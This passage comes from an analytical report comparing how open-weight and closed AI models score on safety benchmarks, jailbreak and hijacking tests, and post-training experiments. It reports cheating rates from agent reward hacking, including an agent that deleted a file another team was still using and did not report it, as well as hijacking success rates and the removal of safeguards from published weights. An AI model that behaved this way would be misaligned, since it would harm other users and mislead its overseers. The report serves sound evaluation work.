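The complaint is fair for two indicators. The first is protection against fine-tuning that disables a model's safeguards. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the customer's data and test the resulting model, but the developer of an open-weight model sees neither the data nor the result. The second is watermarking, which marks AI output so that people can detect it later. Google DeepMind earned praise for its watermarks. An open-weight developer can add watermarks on its own service, but someone who runs the model elsewhere can usually leave them out.

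These two indicators can't explain the low grades. If the domain's nine indicators count equally, these two make up 2/9 × 1/6, or 3.7%, of the overall score. Going from zero to full marks on both would add 0.16 points. That would raise Z.ai from 0.88 to 1.04, still well below Meta, and Mistral from 0.33 to 0.49. The experts could have given these indicators more weight, but Mistral also failed four of the other five domains, and a company that publishes its model weights can still adopt a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework.

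Some indicators could favour open-weight developers. One covers support for outside safety research, including access to models, and published weights give researchers a great deal of access. Open-weight developers can satisfy the indicator on monitoring models for misbehaviour as easily as anyone else, because it concerns a company's internal use of its own models.

### HELM Safety and AILuminate

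HELM Safety, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2024, averages a model's scores on five existing tests. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic contain harmful requests. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. XSTest is the only one that measures over-refusal, and it measures other things too, so over-refusal counts for less than a fifth of the average. A companion leaderboard, HELM AIR-Bench, uses requests based on government regulations and companies' own policies.

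The AI Safety Index uses both, along with TrustLLM and a group of tests from the Center for AI Safety. Reviewers of this benchmark evidence found that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the other companies, but Alibaba did better than they had expected, so the open-weight developers are not all at the bottom.

The industry consortium MLCommons grades the safety of models with its AILuminate benchmark. The first full version, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Most of its grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system built from small open-weight models.

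| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its responses. Models that break them in 1.1% and 2.9% of responses would both be graded Good, although the second fails more than twice as often. If MLCommons later switched to a reference that failed only 1% of the time, the first model would still be Good and the second would drop to Fair, even though neither model had changed. The grades also don't account for over-refusal.

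Open-weight models received both the highest and lowest grades in the first results. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE were rated Very Good, the same as the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B were rated one grade lower, Good, and the open-weight OLMo 7B, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, was rated Poor. These models are now about two years old, but the results show that small open-weight models could match the best closed ones of their time on plain harmful requests.

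### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and its main page gives separate results instead of a combined score. An average would be hard to interpret because the models don't all have results on the same benchmarks. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight.

One benchmark measures cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished or breaks a boundary to finish it. Unlike in misuse, nobody asks the agent for anything harmful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

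Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the cheating rates.

| Model | Kind | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6–44.1% |
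| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The closed models range from 0.8% to 62.8%, a much wider spread than among the open-weight models. The best open-weight model did slightly better than the worst Gemini 4 model, and all four open-weight models did better than Grok 4.7. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top closed models and any open-weight model is too large to be noise.

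Open-weight models do much worse than closed models on agent hijacking. The tracker estimates the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models were close behind the two Gemini models.

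The size of the gap depends on how many attacks are counted. If the attacks were independent, Nemotron's figure would correspond to about 17% per attack, Kimi's to about 7% and Argon's to about 0.2%. The gap between Nemotron and Argon would then be 17 percentage points for one attack, compared with 92 for 15. The same weakness could therefore affect a combined score very differently depending on which number was used.

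Nemotron also did worst in Gray Swan's November 2026 red-teaming competition, where people broke it in 11.4% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 models to break, at 0.3%.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that companies hosting an open-weight model for their staff want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. The tracker is useful to them because they may have no provider's filters to fall back on. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes, and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did not score well, so the partnership doesn't appear to have helped it.

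### Safety scores and general capability

A common objection to all these rankings is that safety scores largely track general capability. If so, closed models may score better mainly because they are more capable, and their lead would be weak evidence of how much work went into safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that scores on some safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. The researchers ran many models on standard capability tests and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. The benchmarks that followed it closely included tests of ethical judgement and of avoiding common misconceptions. A developer could therefore advertise progress on safety after only training a more capable model.

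TrustLLM, one of the suites in the AI Safety Index, likewise found in 2024 that more useful models were generally more trustworthy and closed models usually beat open ones. Some of this is because the tests partly measure ability. A BBQ question may describe two people and ask which one committed a crime when the text doesn't say. Answering "unknown" takes careful reading as well as a lack of prejudice. The Center for AI Safety's tests in the index include calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which also depends partly on ability.

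But the objection is much weaker for the measures that matter most for comparing open-weight and closed models. Ren and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and jailbreak resistance, and safety scores on tests of dangerous knowledge got worse as models became more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's competition data also showed only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack.

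The tracker's results give mixed evidence on whether safety improves with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But developers may also have worked on cheating between releases, and Flash models are built for speed. Two Gemini 4 models are the hardest to hijack, yet models in the same family cheat several times as often as OpenAI's best. If capability were the main cause, the same models should lead on every test.

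A researcher could check how much capability matters by fitting a line to many models' capability and safety scores, then comparing each model with the line. Suppose safety rises by half a point for every point of capability, and a closed model is 10 points more capable and 20 points safer than an open-weight one. Capability would account for 5 of the 20 points, leaving 15 unexplained. The fitted line wouldn't establish causation, because companies with large budgets may pay for both more computing power and more safety work.

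Someone studying safety training needs this correction, but someone choosing an email assistant doesn't, because an agent that resists hijacking only because it is capable still protects the user.

### Where the rankings agree

The rankings agree most about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the AI Safety Index, their models had the seven lowest cheating rates, and no random attack in FAR.AI's search produced a universal jailbreak for them. xAI received a failing grade on the index, its Grok 4.7 had the second-highest cheating rate, and an earlier Grok was the cheapest model for FAR.AI to jailbreak.

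Google's rank depends heavily on the test. It is third in the index and its models are the hardest to hijack, but it also has the model that cheats most. An average would put Google somewhere in the middle, which would mislead both a buyer worried about hijacked email and one worried about agents that cheat.

Open-weight models usually rank below the best closed ones, but their rank against other closed models varies. Nemotron and Kimi rank far behind on hijacking but ahead of Grok 4.7 on cheating, and some small open-weight models beat GPT-4o on AILuminate. Concordia AI's risk scores differed more between developers than between open-weight and closed models.

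The rankings are not fully independent, because the index counts HELM Safety among its evidence and HELM Safety reuses HarmBench and XSTest.

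## What the differences show about safety post-training

Open-weight models do worse than the best closed models on most safety tests, and people often infer that their developers are worse at safety post-training. That inference needs five premises:

1. The tests measured the trained models, not filters run by their providers.
2. The models were similar in size, capability and release date.
3. Both developers wanted their models to refuse the same requests.
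4. The attacks and judges were equally fair to both.
5. The difference came from post-training, not from pretraining data.

Very few published comparisons of an open-weight model with a closed one satisfy all five conditions. Better evidence comes from experiments that start from a single base model and change only the post-training.

### Filters

Filters account for much of closed models' refusal of biology and cybersecurity requests. CAISI left filters on for closed models only, so gaps between closed and open-weight models on those requests are weak evidence about training. Gaps on other tests are better evidence. Filters blocked only about 2% of general harmful requests in one test of 16 models. For Gray Swan's hijacking competition, the organisers asked providers to turn filters off, and attackers still had less success against Claude and GPT models than against open-weight ones.

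When models are compared on harmful requests, filters can make a closed model look better trained than it is, but not worse. Outsiders can't switch the filters off, so only providers and the evaluators who work with them can test the model without filters.

### Size, capability and release date

The hospital-robot study by Nakao and Takemoto is the most thorough check of whether model size and age explain the safety gap. The median violation rate was 23.7% across 26 closed models and 72.8% across 46 open-weight ones.

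The researchers estimated the effects of size and release date on 45 of the open-weight models. Their results amount to this formula:

violation rate = 69.2% − 10.5 × (size) − 13.0 × (release date),

where size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date are both in standard deviations from the average of those models. Larger and newer models were safer, and both effects were far too strong to be chance.

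Nobody can apply the formula directly to closed models without knowing their size, but it gives a sense of scale. For its predicted rate to fall to the closed median, an open-weight model would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations larger than average and newer than average by the same amount. A model of average age would have to be 4.3 standard deviations larger, which is probably well beyond any open-weight model in the study. The closed group also included Claude Haiku models, which Anthropic sells as its small ones, and closed models did better than open-weight ones released at about the same time. Size and date therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

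The make-up of the open-weight group also explains part of the gap. The group includes 14 medical models fine-tuned from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Most started from Llama 3 or 3.1, and Llama was the least safe family in the study, with an average violation rate of 80.7%. Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall and lowered the rate in only seven of the 14 models. Including these models therefore mostly counts their base models' existing weakness again.

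After accounting for size and date, Nakao and Takemoto found that an open-weight model's family explained almost none of the remaining variation. This is mild evidence that the main open-weight developers were about equally good at safety training at any given time. The evidence is only mild because the analysis covered four families, and the researchers themselves call the result suggestive.

Indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain the closed models' lead either. The researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one, and the models refused 11.9% of these on average. Across all 72 models, the violation rate and the over-refusal rate were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). Within the Claude family, though, models with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless instructions (a correlation of −0.89). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the safest models, refused a third of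 them.

### Differences in policy

A low refusal rate can result from a permissive policy or neglect rather than failed training. The robot study helps separate these explanations because some of its instructions are hard to defend under any policy. One is to push a patient forcefully out of bed, which no developer is likely to have decided its model should do.

Neglect is a more plausible explanation, because developers train refusals mostly on conversations, whereas the robot's controller has to reply with commands in a fixed format. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier findings that models that reliably refuse harmful requests in ordinary text refuse much less often when they have to produce structured output. That would help explain why Llama 3 8B was so safe in a chat test while every Llama model did badly as a robot controller.

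Whether this counts as worse safety post-training depends partly on the definition. If training makes a model behave safely in chat but not when it controls a robot, the training has succeeded at what the developer probably tested, but someone choosing a model for a hospital would still be right to call it inadequate.

### Attacks and judges

Jailbreak studies often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. For a fair comparison, they require that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that each estimate be accurate.

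The first condition requires the same requests, the same number of tries and attackers with the same access. Equal access is hard to arrange because an attacker can develop some attacks directly on an open model's published weights, but has to develop them on a different model before trying them on a closed one. If such an attack works less often on the closed model, the reason may be the attacker's lack of access to its weights rather than better training.

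The number of tries can matter as much as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A tester who allows many random tries on an open-weight model but only one on a closed model would find a large gap even if both were equally well trained.

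Other settings can also favour one model. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched the reasoning mode of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, though the smallest increase could be due to chance.

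The second condition, accuracy, depends on the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy varies with the model whose answers it grades. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge correctly graded about 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from a larger Gemma model. All four models in the audit were open-weight, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text. The audit therefore can't show whether judges are more or less accurate on closed models.

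In at least one known case, judging errors made a closed model look less safe than it was. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

The formula for judge error also limits how large a false gap can be. If models A and B have the same true success rate α, the expected difference between their scores is

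α × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − α) × (FPR_A − FPR_B).

If two models are equally safe, any gap that judge error creates between their measured violation rates is a weighted average of two differences, one in how often the judge catches each model's real violations and one in how often it raises false alarms. The gap can't be larger than the bigger of these differences. To produce a 49-point gap, the judge would have to be at least 49 points more likely to catch real violations by one model, or at least 49 points more likely to raise a false alarm about it. Judge error can easily account for a gap of 5 or 10 points, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the largest gaps between open-weight and closed models.

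The judge in the robot study was GPT-5.4, and language models sometimes favour answers from their own family. There is little sign of that here, since the GPT models had a higher average violation rate (36.9%) than the Gemini (28.0%) or Claude (13.5%) models.

### Pretraining data

Post-training starts from a model that pretraining has already shaped. Two developers could be equally good at safety post-training and still get different results because they pretrained their models on different data.

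Pretraining determines much of what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. Their strictest filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A gentler filter used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that had been flagged.

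The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed no worse on anything else the researchers tested. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as the best post-training safeguards did. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

Filtering of this kind would improve scores on some safety tests but not others. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still try to answer if it hasn't been trained to refuse. BioTIER would count that attempt as compliance because it doesn't check accuracy. Such a model would look safe on a test that requires a working exploit or an accurate protocol.

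Pretraining data can also influence how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models that had different pretraining but identical post-training. A model with ordinary pretraining data gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for one whose data included extra text about well-behaved AI. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect from a stage between pretraining and post-training. Teaching Qwen3-4B to reason about safety at that stage cut the attack success rate from 11.4% to 5.9%, even though the later fine-tuning used the model's own answers in both cases.

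Removing harmful text from training data can backfire, though. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model trained only on the safest part of a dataset was easier to attack than one trained on all of it, probably because the safest part had too few examples of unsafe content. Adding rephrased unsafe material helped. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two other studies in which it was harder to get a model to refuse correctly if it had been trained on less undesirable content. Heavy filtering could therefore produce a model with less knowledge of how to do harm but worse refusal scores.

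Outsiders can rarely tell how much of this applies to a given pair of models, because most frontier developers do some basic filtering but few describe it in detail. Filtering is also hard to do well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors, damage to dataset quality, and the problem that the same text can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet established which training content produces which capabilities.

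Beam is one of the easier cases for separating the effects of post-training from those of data filtering. Reflection AI removed duplicates, explicit content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data, but left filters for specific harms to future work. Beam's refusals of requests about weapons or hacking therefore probably come much more from post-training than from filtering.

### Changing only the post-training

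The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Tülu and Olmo models along with the weights, so researchers can remove the safety examples and see what changes. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports an experiment in which the institute fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on its full set of demonstrations and once on that set without the safety data. The average score on six safety benchmarks was 93.1 with the safety data and 74.7 without it. The average of the other 11 scores differed by about half a point.

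This is direct evidence that safety post-training works and need not make a model less capable. The 18-point effect may be somewhat inflated, because two of the six benchmarks come from the same collections as some of the safety examples. The score of 74.7 without any safety data is surprisingly high, and the model may have learned some refusals by imitation, since many of the remaining demonstrations came from GPT-4o and similar models.

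*Tulu 3* also scores four models that descend from Llama 3.1 70B. They share their pretraining and their size, and all are open-weight.

| Model | Safety score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (Meta's own version) | 76.5 |
| Nemotron Llama 3.1 70B (Nvidia) | 69.0 |
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B | 57.9 |

Post-training must account for this 30-point range, but not all of the range reflects differences in developers' skill. The Hermes 4 report gives higher scores to models that refuse less, so its developer evidently prefers such models.

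Later stages of post-training can undo some of the earlier safety work. Tülu 3 8B had a safety score of 93.1 after learning from demonstrations, but the score fell to 85.5 in the finished model, after preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the drop was in jailbreak resistance. The score on one set of public jailbreaks fell from 88.3 to 62.0, while the score on HarmBench's plain requests fell only from 98.4 to 94.7. The score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions, rose slightly. A developer can therefore weaken a model's resistance to attack while keeping the same policy on what the model should refuse.

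Safety data is a small part of the post-training for the institute's later Olmo 3 models. In Think, the version trained to reason at length, safety prompts make up about 4% of the demonstrations and 6% of the preference data, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The prompts for reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat. In one experiment, adding safety data slightly improved the model's other skills on average, but the institute did not report a safety score for that experiment.

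Latif and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing 12 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests. The table shows the share of final answers that an AI judge classified as unsafe.

| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after demonstrations | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
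| Think, after demonstrations | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training as a whole cut the unsafe rate by more than half in every case, and nearly all of the reduction came in the first stage. After that, the results depend on the test. Latif and colleagues found that preference training made both versions less safe, whereas the institute's own safety score for Think rose from 65.8 to 67.7 at the same stage. The Instruct and Think versions also differ in their data and goals, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on safety.

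Some of the other Olmo versions show that the unsafe rate can change a lot without safety training. The institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model with several goals, none of them safety. On SORRY-Bench, a version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, a mathematics version 35.1% and a general version 55.7%. Comparing only the instruction-following and general versions would show a 45-point safety gap between models with equally little safety training.

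In the same study, Latif and colleagues gave the two sets of requests to three large commercial models through their providers' services. Between 3.4% and 5.5% of these models' answers were unsafe on SORRY-Bench, and between 2.5% and 4.3% on AILuminate. The finished Olmo 3 Instruct fell within the commercial range on SORRY-Bench, but its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate was more than twice that of the worst commercial model. This is close for a small model with a public recipe, no provider filters and little safety data. The comparison doesn't cover over-refusal, so Olmo's results may partly come from refusing harmless requests.

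Other small models comply more often when the requests are reworded. In the same study, the open-weight Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests but with 91.5% when the researchers used the most effective of 20 writing styles. Training a model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests evidently takes little work, but getting it to refuse reworded versions takes more.

Even fairly small changes to post-training data can affect robustness. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to trace unsafe behaviour to individual training examples and remove them. Fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B on Tülu data cleaned this way, instead of the original data, lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing examples at random did not help. In *Safety Mid-Training*, the choice of demonstrations had an even larger effect. Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of 11.4%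 after fine-tuning on its own answers and 26.2% after fine-tuning on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fine-tuning on answers from a model with strong safeguards evidently doesn't guarantee similar robustness.

Developers can also improve a model's safety afterwards. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, an open-weight reasoning model, on just 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and its score on a mathematics test hardly changed. The size of the safety improvement is uncertain because this was a single training run and the same AI model judged responses in both the training and the safety test.

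These experiments show that post-training can produce safety gaps as large as many of those between open-weight and closed models. They also make it less likely that open-weight developers are unable to train refusals. The safety training data is public, and a few per cent of it in the training mix is enough to make a large difference on plain harmful requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b also did about as well as its closed o4-mini on harmful requests and known jailbreaks. When an open-weight model answers nearly every plain harmful request, its developer more likely chose not to train refusals, or didn't try very hard, than tried and failed. That reasoning is weaker for jailbreaks, since nobody has published an equally simple method for resisting them.

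### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two latest flagship models could provide a similar test at a much larger scale. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 and did not change the architecture, so the two models share their pretraining and their size of 753 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, and some tasks rewarded the model for finding software flaws. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, a bigger gain in building exploits than Z.ai had intended.

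No published test appears to have used the same harmful requests on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any exploit work in CAISI's ten tasks, nor did GLM-5.3 in CyberDualEval. GLM-5.3 did worse against Anthropic's attacks than GLM-5.2 did against CAISI's public jailbreaks, but the techniques differed, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

If a matched test showed that GLM-5.3 refuses less, the cause would have to be something Z.ai did after pretraining, but not necessarily worse safety training. Tülu 3 lost jailbreak resistance during later training meant largely to improve other skills, and rewarding a model for finding exploits could plausibly do the same. Equal refusal rates wouldn't mean the models were equally dangerous, because GLM-5.3 is much better at the tasks it agrees to do.

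### A lower bound for published weights

All these tests leave a model's learned safeguards in place, but people can remove those safeguards from published weights. The compliance rate in a prompt-based test is therefore only a lower bound on how far someone could misuse an open-weight model. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model afterwards.

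*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists testing models under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Until such tests are routine, refusal scores mainly measure how an open-weight model responds when people use it without modification. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few known measures that could also limit what a modified copy can do.
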